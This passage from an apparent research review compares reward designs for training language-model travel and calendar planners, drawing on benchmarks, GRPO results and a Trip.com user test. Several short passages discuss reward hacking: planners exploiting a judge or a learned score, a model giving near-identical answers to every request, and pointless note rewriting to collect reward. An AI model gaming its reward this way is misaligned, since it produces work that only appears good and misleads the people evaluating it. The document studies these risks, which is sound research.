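That estimate is probably too high. The 60.29% measures agreement with the majority of three experts, but the formula is meant for agreement with one. Under the same assumptions, the majority would be right about 96% of the time, so correcting for its mistakes would raise 60% only to about 62%. The formula also assumes a single correct answer, which is doubtful. One expert may prefer a slow trip and another a full one without either being wrong, and correcting for noise would not then show which plan suits the couple.

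### Training on the program-scored part

Qu and colleagues left all language-model ratings out of the training reward because they expected the planner to learn to exploit the judge. *TREK* rejects such judges even for evaluation, on the grounds that they are biased and unstable and can't certify that a plan is executable. Planners can exploit program checks too, as Penaloza and colleagues found when their model gave nearly the same response to every TravelPlanner request. But a trainer can read and fix a rule, while the reasons behind a judge's rating are harder to identify.

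The training reward was still a hybrid. It kept the gate, the five program-scored quality items and the four preference formulas, but dropped the ratings for variety, landmarks and fulfilment of free-form requests. The team first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate about 2,100 GPT-5.4 plans that passed the checks. They then ran GRPO with eight plans per request, using only minimal requests. They also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the best of five of its own plans.

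The table shows results on the minimal test requests. The share of feasible plans is the format pass rate multiplied by the commonsense pass rate among plans that passed on format. The average for feasible plans alone comes from the October 2025 version of the paper by Qu and colleagues. For the last column, experts chose between two feasible plans, one from GPT-5.4 and one from the 14B model, and only unanimous choices counted.

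| Training of Qwen3-14B | Feasible plans | Average reward | Average reward, feasible plans only | GPT-5.4's win rate with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | −0.72 | 3.05 | 0.701 |
| Imitation | 77.3% | 1.70 | 2.86 | 0.549 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 79.2% | 1.83 | 2.88 | 0.504 |
| GRPO | 80.3% | 1.87 | 2.89 | 0.477 |

GPT-5.4's win rate with experts fell from 0.785 to 0.513 on free-form requests, which GRPO never used in training. The trained model took about 14 seconds to produce a free-form plan, compared with 28 for GPT-5.4, although the two ran on different hardware.

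These results show that a small model can catch up with a much larger one without a judge in the reward, but they provide less evidence about reinforcement learning. Imitation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in GPT-5.4's win rate, and we would expect that rate to move towards 0.5 because the model was imitating GPT-5.4. GRPO then raised the share of feasible plans by three percentage points. However, Qu and colleagues trained each model only once, and in *Planner-R1* repeated runs under the same reward typically differed from their average by at least that much. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, GRPO and rejection fine-tuning scored almost the same on the minimal requests, at 1.25 and 1.26.

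The final win rate of 0.477 is also uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons, but its p-value of 0.63 fits about 110 to 150. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.56, so the two models may be equal or either may be somewhat better.

Nearly all the gain in average reward came from making more plans feasible. Among feasible plans, average reward barely changed after imitation, from 2.86 to 2.89 on minimal requests and from 3.56 to 3.52 on free-form ones. (The untrained model's 3.05 probably reflects easier requests, since it rarely succeeded on the others.) Group normalisation may explain why the average stayed flat. If seven plans in a group earn about 2.9 and one earns −3 for failing on format, the standard deviation is about 1.95, so a quality difference of 0.1 between two good plans makes their advantages differ by only about 0.05. Quality has its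 full effect only when all eight plans pass, which at a pass rate of 77% happens in about 13% of groups if plans fail independently. The experiment therefore puts little optimisation pressure on the preference formulas, and the experts' lack of objections to the results is weak evidence that the formulas would hold up under more pressure.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether the program-scored part alone can stand in for the full score. They ranked the systems by the quality of their feasible plans under each version and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. τ was 0.85 on minimal requests but −0.07 on free-form requests, where the language-model ratings alone gave 0.88. The free-form results are partly due to the large weight that the full score gives to the rating for fulfilling the request. Still,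 a trainer using only the program-scored part would have almost no signal about whether a requested Harry Potter trail included anything related to Harry Potter.

Trip.com then tested the trained model on its users. Across 539,000 generated itineraries, users accepted 16.1% from the 14B model and 7.35% from the closed general-purpose model it replaced. This is the best evidence so far that the training produced plans people want. But the test compared two complete systems, so faster answers, fewer broken plans and better trips could each have raised acceptance. The older system also had no training on Trip.com's task.

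### Retries, solvers and code

Qu and colleagues compared this training with methods that do more work on each request. These are the results on free-form requests:

| System | Feasible plans | Average reward | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 70.4% | 1.81 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with retries | 82.1% | 3.13 | 106.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with *ChinaTravel*'s solver method | 1.8% | −2.89 | 46.4 |
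| Qwen3-14B alone | 34.7% | −0.24 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B with retries | 46.2% | 0.27 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after GRPO | 70.9% | 2.20 | 14.0 |

Retries with GPT-5.4 gave the best plans, so the case for training depends on speed and on how little retries helped the smaller model. The retry loop also had the advantage of feedback from the benchmark's own program checks. Someone planning a holiday months ahead may be happy to wait two minutes for a better plan.

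The solver's failures came from the translation step. One user wanted a trip around Beijing with a meeting all day tomorrow and a rest on Thursday. The translation required attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest", which don't exist, so the solver found no plan. Another user asked for "Jiuzhaigou hotels", and the solver searched for a hotel with exactly that name. A third wanted to spend the night on a train. The translation required a departure after eleven at night or an arrival before six in the morning, which excluded a train running from eight at night to eight in the morning. A second solver, adapted from the work of Ju and Jiang, passed the format check on 12.8% of free-form requests. *ChinaTravel*'s method did much better on minimal requests, with 57% of plans feasible, because there was less to mistranslate.

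Some of the figures for GPT-5.4 may not come from that model, because the solver results on minimal requests are identical to those Qu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o in October 2025. A better translator would presumably not make the mistake of searching for an attraction called "Meeting".

Letting the model write code didn't help on TripScore, though it did on COMPASS. On 50 minimal requests, Claude Code took 204 seconds per plan and earned an average reward of 1.27, while the same model answering directly took 38 seconds and earned 2.48. In 84% of cases, Claude Code wrote no code or used it only trivially. In COMPASS, the goal is the cheapest package or the most features, which a script can find by sorting, whereas in TripScore the model is given all the data and has to plan a good trip.

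### The case for learning the score from people

Supporters of learned preference scores can cite the same logs. If 38.3% of users write requests that no rule can score, a reward without a judge or a learned model leaves out what those users asked for. The formulas aren't neutral either, since someone at Trip.com decided that a day with less than four hours of activities is too empty. A score learned from people's choices replaces that guess with evidence. If the score is wrong, a constraint gate limits the harm, because the worst outcome is a feasible trip that the travelers don't much like.

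*From Feasibility to Desirability* (Dev, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this principle for FlyEnJoy, an iPhone travel app. The planner writes itineraries without a language model. Five search programs each produce an itinerary that respects opening hours, travel times and the traveller's daily limits. The planner uses a learned score to pick one, and a final program makes small edits that raise the score, discarding any that would break a constraint.

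The score comes from 2,519 choices between pairs of itineraries in more than 100 American cities. It uses about 20 features, such as waiting time and how evenly the days are filled, and a standard model of paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

If two itineraries have the same score *R*, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 1 point gives the better one a 73% chance. Some features combine the schedule with the traveller's chosen pace, which means long gaps between visits can raise the score for a relaxed traveller and lower it for one who wants full days. This would avoid the couple's problem with TripScore's weights, provided they tell the app that they want a relaxed trip. Dev and colleagues also fixed the direction of some effects in advance. For example, more travel time can never raise the score, which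 removes one way for a search to exploit a quirk in the data.

The model predicted the preferred itinerary in 66.5% of choices held out from training, compared with 52.2% for the best single feature, the number of attractions. Two people judging the same 50 pairs agreed on 78% of them. More data of the same kind would hardly help, because accuracy levelled off after about 1,200 comparisons. The 66.5% isn't comparable with TripScore's 60%, because the pairs came from different planners and cities, and Trip.com's experts were comparing plans from strong language models, whose plans may have been harder to tell apart.

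There is less evidence about what happens once a program optimises the score. Dev and colleagues report that itineraries picked by the score won 67.8% of comparisons, against 56.6% for the best single search program. But they calculated this from the choices already collected, by counting how often the score and the person picked the same itinerary, so the 67.8% figure largely repeats the accuracy figure. The final edits raised the average score from 7.18 to 7.46, but nobody compared the edited itineraries with the originals. Because the score ranks the search programs in nearly the same order as people do, Dev and colleagues infer that people would prefer the edited itineraries. The edits could still exploit the score's errors, which is a risk whenever a program optimises a preference score.

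After the app adopted the system, the share of itineraries that users completed rose by 91%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that other changes, such as growth in the app's audience, could have contributed. The new system also replaced a single planning rule with five programs, a learned score and an editor, so the rise can't be credited to the score alone.

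### Judges as rewards

A language-model judge can read a free-form request, which a score based on 20 fixed features can't, and training with such judges has sometimes worked well. Ning and colleagues trained DiDi's planner entirely on a language model's pass-or-fail verdicts. The share of plans that human reviewers passed also rose, from 58% to 70% for the eight-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 82% for the larger one, which suggests the planner hadn't mainly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. However, the judge compared plans with search results and stated requirements, which leaves less room for opinion than rating how restful a trip would be. When reviewers assessed the larger model's plans for real users on seven qualities, it scored lowest on personal requirements, at 76.6%.

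Outside travel, *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that computer-use agents trained with a model-based reward did at least as well as those trained with the environment's own rules. The agents' tasks also have definite outcomes, such as whether a presentation was edited correctly.

Judges can fail as rewards even when the model being trained doesn't exploit them. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, an untrained judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. At that rate, if the marks were independent, all eight answers in a group would get full marks about 69% of the time, and the judge's scores would then add nothing to training. A reward model trained on good and deliberately damaged answers to the same problem worked better because it had learned to distinguish between such answers, as group-relative training requires.

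Fluent writing may partly explain high scores. In *TRACE* (2026), a tourism recommendation benchmark, a judge gave every language-model system an average between 3.5 and 4.6 out of 5 and every template-based system about 1.3 to 1.5. *TRACE* links this gap to judges' known bias towards fluent text. The language models may also have made better recommendations, but a planner that already writes fluently can't learn much from a judge whose scores mainly reflect fluency.

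Published agreement between judges and people varies widely, largely because the tasks differ. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and human raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the 100 plans were designed to differ in how personalised they were, which makes them easy to tell apart. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a judge's ratings on a five-point scale differed from individual annotators' by 0.77 on average, while the annotators differed from their own median by 0.62. The corresponding figures in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) were closer, at 0.52 and 0.48. Errors of this size matter little when a benchmark averages hundreds of plans. In training, the judge has to rank eight plans for the same request, often written by a model whose outputs have become similar in style. If the judge scores all eight too low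 by the same amount, subtracting the group average removes the error, but errors that differ from plan to plan can reverse the ranking.

Agreement with experts can also be poor on the comparison that matters, between a model before and after training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared research plans from a trained model with those from a reference model. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts' majority only 50% of the time, and a vote among three judges agreed 69% of the time. Agreement was higher on whether a plan addressed its requirements than on whether it was clear how to carry it out.

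Different scorers can favour different planners. In the TripTailor results from Shen and colleagues, the language-model judges preferred o1-mini's plan to the original for 23.2% of requests and GPT-4o's for 12.9%. The reward model reversed the order, with 12.4% for o1-mini and 22.3% for GPT-4o. It was trained to distinguish the itinerary for a request from the itinerary for a similar request. A language model had rewritten those itineraries, but the trips came from online travel agencies, so the training pairs didn't include trips planned by the planners the reward model later scored. A planner trained to get high scores from one of these scorers might get lower scores from the other, and neither result shows which scorer the couple would agree with. The same doubt applies to the learned preference term in TourPlanner's reward.

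### An experiment with real travellers

None of these planning studies isolates the effect of using a judge in the reward. Qu and colleagues measured users' choices but trained only on program scores. Ning and colleagues trained on a judge's verdicts but did not train the same planner on program checks for comparison. Dev and colleagues changed the planner and the score at the same time.

Trip.com would be well placed to run the missing comparison. It could train three versions of the same imitation-trained model behind the same gate. The first would be rewarded only for feasible plans, the second also by the program-scored quality and preference formulas, and the third by language-model ratings as well. Each version would need several training runs, and the training requests should include free-form ones, because a judge can add the most there. Trip.com would then give users plans from a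 randomly chosen version, keeping response time equal across versions.

Detecting a rise in acceptance from 16.1% to 17.1%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 22,000 itineraries per version. At 10,000 requests a day, testing three versions would take about a week, or longer if the same people make many requests.

If users accepted the judge-trained plans more often, fears of reward hacking would seem exaggerated for training of that length, at least with a gate. If the judge's ratings rose during training while acceptance stayed flat or fell, the model would be exploiting the judge, and testing earlier checkpoints would show when this began. If the first two versions tied, that would suggest the preference formulas add little beyond feasibility. The flat average for feasible plans is already some evidence of this.

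However, people accept a plan before they take the trip. The couple might accept plan B because its six attractions a day look exciting, then regret it by the second afternoon. To find out whether trips that people enjoy get higher scores, Trip.com would have to ask travelers again after they got home.

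## What calendar scheduling adds to the travel evidence

Travellers can judge a trip only after they get home, and few people travel often enough for a planner to learn their habits. Office workers choose between meetings every week, and their calendars record each choice. For a single meeting, a program can try every possible time, so the hard constraints are easy to check and often easy to meet. Calendar scheduling therefore tests whether the travel findings hold when most of the difficulty lies in the preferences.

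### Five valid times and one accepted answer

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a planning benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes an example in which Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00. If the meeting starts on the hour or half hour, five of the 16 possible start times work for both: 9:30, 11:00, 11:30, 16:00 and 16:30.

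A verifier that checks when Melissa and the other attendee are available accepts all five meeting times, so only preferences can rank them. At 9:30 Melissa would come straight from another meeting, and at 16:30 both would have to stay until the end of the day.

The request adds that the group would like to meet at "their earliest availability", which makes 9:30 the only correct answer. Zheng and colleagues added wishes like this one, or periods to avoid, to their calendar tasks so that each task has a single solution. They count an answer as correct only if it matches that solution exactly. An answer of 11:00, when both people are free, scores zero, the same as 10:00, when Melissa is busy. As with cuisine in TravelPlanner, the benchmark treats a wish as a hard constraint.

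Each of the 1,000 calendar tasks involves either two to seven people on one day or two people over up to five days. In 2024, with five solved examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 48.9% correctly, GPT-4o 43.7%, GPT-4 41.2%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 34.3% and GPT-3.5 19.9%. These scores are now out of date, and because answers were graded by exact match, they don't show how many of the wrong answers were times that everyone could have attended.

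### From simple meetings to hospital rosters

By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, could solve these calendar tasks easily. Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) responded in *BENCHAGENTS* with BA-CALENDAR, 2,000 harder requests involving up to ten people and seven days. A request can fix the meeting's length, require free time before and after it, rule out weekends or block certain hours. GPT-4o wrote the code that generates the requests and checks the answers, and the researchers reviewed the code.

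These checks accept any time that meets the constraints, unlike exact matching. In one request, two people need an hour with five free minutes before and after. Both are free on Monday from 9:30 to 12:30, so any start from 9:35 to 11:25 passes, and there are other openings later in the week.

The gap between micro and macro pass rates also appears in calendar scheduling. When Butt and colleagues scored seven models by the share of answers that met every constraint, rather than the share of constraints met, performance dropped by nearly 50% for most of them. The drop was smallest for o1-preview, which also recognised about 70% of impossible requests, while most models recognised fewer than 40%.

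All the models struggled with meetings marked as high priority. BA-CALENDAR requires these meetings to take the first slot that satisfies every other constraint, which again turns an ambiguous label into a hard constraint. The result fits the idea that a requirement is harder to meet when a model has to combine more facts. A model can check a meeting's length with one subtraction, but to show that a slot is the first, it has to rule out every earlier one. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, later tested nine models on BA-CALENDAR and seven other tasks. Models trained to reason at length did better on all eight, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder.

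The best models now make few mistakes on everyday scheduling. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 problems in Bangla, 256 of them with no solution, about things like appointments, journeys and staff rosters. In one, a student has to spend ten minutes printing her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel for 25 minutes. The earliest she can arrive is 8:35, which is in time if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7% of the problems correctly. Qwen3.5-27B answered 80.3% correctly when it could reason first and 30.9% when it had to answer directly.

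These problems include preferences, but the request specifies them completely. For example, the best schedule might be the one that finishes earliest, with ties broken by earliest start and then by task number. Because the goals have a fixed order and there is a rule for ties, each solvable problem has one correct answer, and a program can check a preference as easily as a budget.

Much larger problems are still difficult. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, published in August, took 1,132 standard problems from operations research and turned them into ordinary language. They cover factory jobs that share machines, projects whose tasks share resources, nurse rosters and university timetables. Thirteen models produced feasible schedules for an average of 15.2% of them:

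| Problems | Number | Average constraints | GPT-5.5 feasible | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | 262 | 696 | 98.1% | 14.5% |
| Projects, one way to do each task | 400 | 322 | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Projects, several ways to do each task | 300 | 740 | 56.7% | 17.5% |
| University timetables | 21 | 157 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Nurse rosters, competition set | 69 | 107 | 63.8% | 63.1% |
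| Nurse rosters, library set | 80 | 30 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| All | 1,132 | | 55.9% | 15.2% |

As in travel plans, rare errors add up over this many constraints. But the number of constraints doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.5 did far better on factory jobs than on timetables that had less than a quarter as many constraints.

The instructions also limited the models, which had to write only the schedule, starting with its first line, and could not use code or outside tools. This prevented them from reasoning in their visible answers, so only models that reason privately before answering could reason at all. Differences in default settings may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which produced feasible schedules for only 3.7% of the problems. The models are also from spring 2026 or earlier.

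Sharma and Sharma scored quality separately, by comparing each feasible schedule with the best known solution. GPT-5.5's median schedule was 10.5% worse than the best known, but its average was 741% worse because a few schedules were extremely poor. In the factory problems, running one operation at a time breaks no rules, although it leaves most machines idle. Some of the worst schedules may come from shortcuts like this, and a reward for feasibility alone would give them the maximum score.

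### A ranked list of wishes

In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what people want from a meeting time by asking 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary for a week. Each time they scheduled a meeting, the employees wrote down their request, looked at the times a commercial calendar tool suggested and noted what they would change. The diaries covered 114 meetings and contained 211 preferences.

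About 54% of the preferences were about the day or time. Others were about who had to attend, breaks between meetings, or commitments missing from the work calendar, such as picking up a child. Of the initial requests, 57% left out the meeting's length and 28% left out the period in which it should take place. Like Trip.com's users, these employees gave the system much less information than most benchmarks do.

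The researchers then built MeetMate, an assistant that combines a language model with constraint programming, in which a program searches for the choice that best satisfies a set of rules. The language model turns each wish into a short Python function that returns 1 if a time satisfies the wish and 0 if it doesn't. The program then picks the time with the highest weighted total:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t}\sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

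Here $f_i$ is the function for wish *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. The system, rather than the user, sets the weights. It keeps the wishes in order of priority and chooses weights so that each wish always takes precedence over those below it. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 do this for three wishes, because each is larger than the sum of the weights below it.

Suppose Gerald and Melissa want a time when both are free, then a half-hour break beforehand, and then a meeting before noon. Six of the possible starts would score:

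| Start | Both free (4) | Break beforehand (2) | Before noon (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| 10:00 | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 11:00 | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| 11:30 | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| 16:00 | yes | no | no | 4 |
| 16:30 | yes | yes | no | 6 |

The system would suggest 11:30. If all three wishes had a weight of 1, 10:00 would score 2 and 16:00 would score 1, so a time Melissa can't make would rank above one she can. Compensation is therefore as much a risk in calendar scheduling as in travel planning, and a large enough weight on the hard constraint prevents it in both.

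MeetMate also lets the user decide which constraints are flexible. In one example, a request goes to the top of the list if the user says they "need" it, but to fourth place if they add "if possible". Even a person's attendance can move down the list if it is optional. TravelPlanner's checks don't account for such differences in wording.

Search is fast for a single meeting. Lawless and colleagues report that checking 100,000 possible times against 10,000 constraints takes less than ten seconds, whereas ChinaTravel's method often used up its five minutes without finding a trip. Translating language into rules is still the weak point. When Lawless and colleagues tested GPT-4 on wishes from the diaries, which another model call had first shortened, 97.2% of the functions it wrote ran. Of the meeting times those functions accepted, 95.8% satisfied the wish, and the functions accepted 94.0% of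 all the times that satisfied it. GPT-4 was less reliable at judging whether the system had the information a wish required, with 79.8% accuracy.

Ten people then used MeetMate, running on the older GPT-3, to schedule meetings at an imaginary company. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and the researchers did not report success rates. They counted 14 language model errors, including six in the logic of the code, such as turning "after 11am" into a test for times before 11. Participants couldn't see the code or the list of preferences. When the system reversed a 24-hour limit, one participant attributed the odd suggestions to something else. So translation errors are easier to correct than a trained model's habits only if the system shows people the translated rules.

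Another participant said throughout the session that they wanted the earliest time when all required attendees were free, but turned down a late-afternoon slot because they had started work at seven. NATURAL PLAN would have counted that slot as correct if no earlier one existed. Seven of the ten participants preferred to see several suggestions, which fits the travel finding that people often learn which trade-offs they would accept only when they see the options.

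### Learning priorities from past choices

MeetMate relies only on the wishes that users type. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can infer priorities from earlier decisions instead. In its benchmark, CalConflictBench, a model manages a simulated person's calendar for a year. It makes 104 decisions, each time accepting one of several overlapping events and declining the rest. It receives the organisation chart and up to 20 of the person's past decisions, but not the rules that determine the right answer.

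The researchers based those rules on interviews with people who work in research laboratories and technology companies. Each role has its own priorities, such as meeting deadlines or supervising staff. In one example, a doctoral student must choose among a planning meeting, an equipment check, help with some code, a reading group and a careers workshop. The right answer is the equipment check, because missing it could spoil the student's data.

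With five events to choose from, random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and barely improved over the year. Giving models more of the person's history didn't reliably help.

Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to keep a list of up to ten short notes about the person's priorities and to use it when deciding. The reward for decision *t* out of *N* has four terms:

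$$r_t = \lambda_f F_t + \lambda_a A_t + 0.5\,\frac{t}{N}\,K_t + 0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{N}\right)M_t$$

- *F* is 1 if the answer has a valid format.
- *A* is 1 if the model accepts the right event.
- *K* depends on where the model ranks the right event. Among five events, first place earns 1, second place 0.75 and last place 0.
- *M* is 1 if the model makes valid use of its notes.

The weights on format and on making the right decision stay fixed. At the start of the year, when the model knows little about the person, it earns most of the remaining reward by keeping notes. By the last decision, the weight on notes has fallen to zero and the weight on ranking has risen to 0.5. The calendar reward therefore changes within each simulated year, while the staged rewards for travel planning change as training progresses.

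The notes term rewards the model for using its notes even if they are wrong or useless, so a model could earn that reward by rewriting its notes pointlessly. The falling weight limits the reward from doing this. Training also compares eight attempts at the same point in the year, so early decisions, which earn reward differently, don't distort the comparison of later decisions.

The table shows the share of decisions that were wrong over the full year and how much lower that share was in the last quarter than in the first.

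| Model | Error rate | Reduction from first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.35 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.45 | −2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with notes, untrained | 0.41 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 0.27 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with notes, after reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 76.1% |

The large reduction during the year is the best evidence that the trained model learned about the person as it went along. Memorising which kinds of event usually win can't explain the reduction, since that would help as much in January as in December.

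The comparison doesn't show which part of the method mattered most. The model trained by imitation had no notes and learned each decision separately, so the drop from 0.27 to 0.12 could come from the notes, from training over many decisions or from the reward. Li and colleagues did not test the four terms separately.

The priorities are also much tidier than a real person's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out fatigue, stress and not being in the mood for meetings, among other things. They trained the model on simulated people whose priorities came from the same kind of rules, which may have made the test people easier for it to understand. The requirement to accept only one event can be artificial too. The student's equipment check ends at 14:40 and the reading group starts at 14:38, so a real student could go to both by arriving at the reading group two minutes late.

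### When feasible answers are easy to find

In CalConflictBench, accepting any one event and declining the others leaves no clash, so a model can break the hard constraint only by giving an invalid answer. The reward therefore doesn't need a gate to keep a high preference score from offsetting a broken constraint. The reward's success doesn't show that a travel reward could omit the gate, because a trip can match the travelers' preferences perfectly and still exceed their budget.

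The need for partial credit also depends on how hard feasible answers are to find. For Gerald and Melissa, a model picking one of the 16 starts at random would find a valid time 31% of the time. With eight such guesses per request in training, 95% of groups would include at least one valid time. But on TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B needed partial credit to start learning. Large rosters and timetables are more like TravelPlanner, so trainers would probably need partial credit there too.

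The opposite problem arises much sooner with simple calendars. If a model finds a valid time 98% of the time, all eight answers are valid in 85% of groups, and training depends almost entirely on the preference score. This isn't a problem in CalConflictBench because its rules supply a correct answer for every choice, but an assistant for real people would have to rely on what they accepted in the past. Someone may accept a meeting because their manager called it, even though they would have preferred another.

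For a single meeting, there is also little reason to train a model to find a free slot, since a program can check every slot in seconds. Training is more useful for predicting which free slot the person would choose. The same may be true of travel once a program can reliably find feasible trips, but the couple would give a planner far less to learn from. Even the shortened years that Li and colleagues used for training had 20 decisions each. If the couple take two trips a year and the planner learns only which trip they chose, it would need ten years to see 20 decisions.
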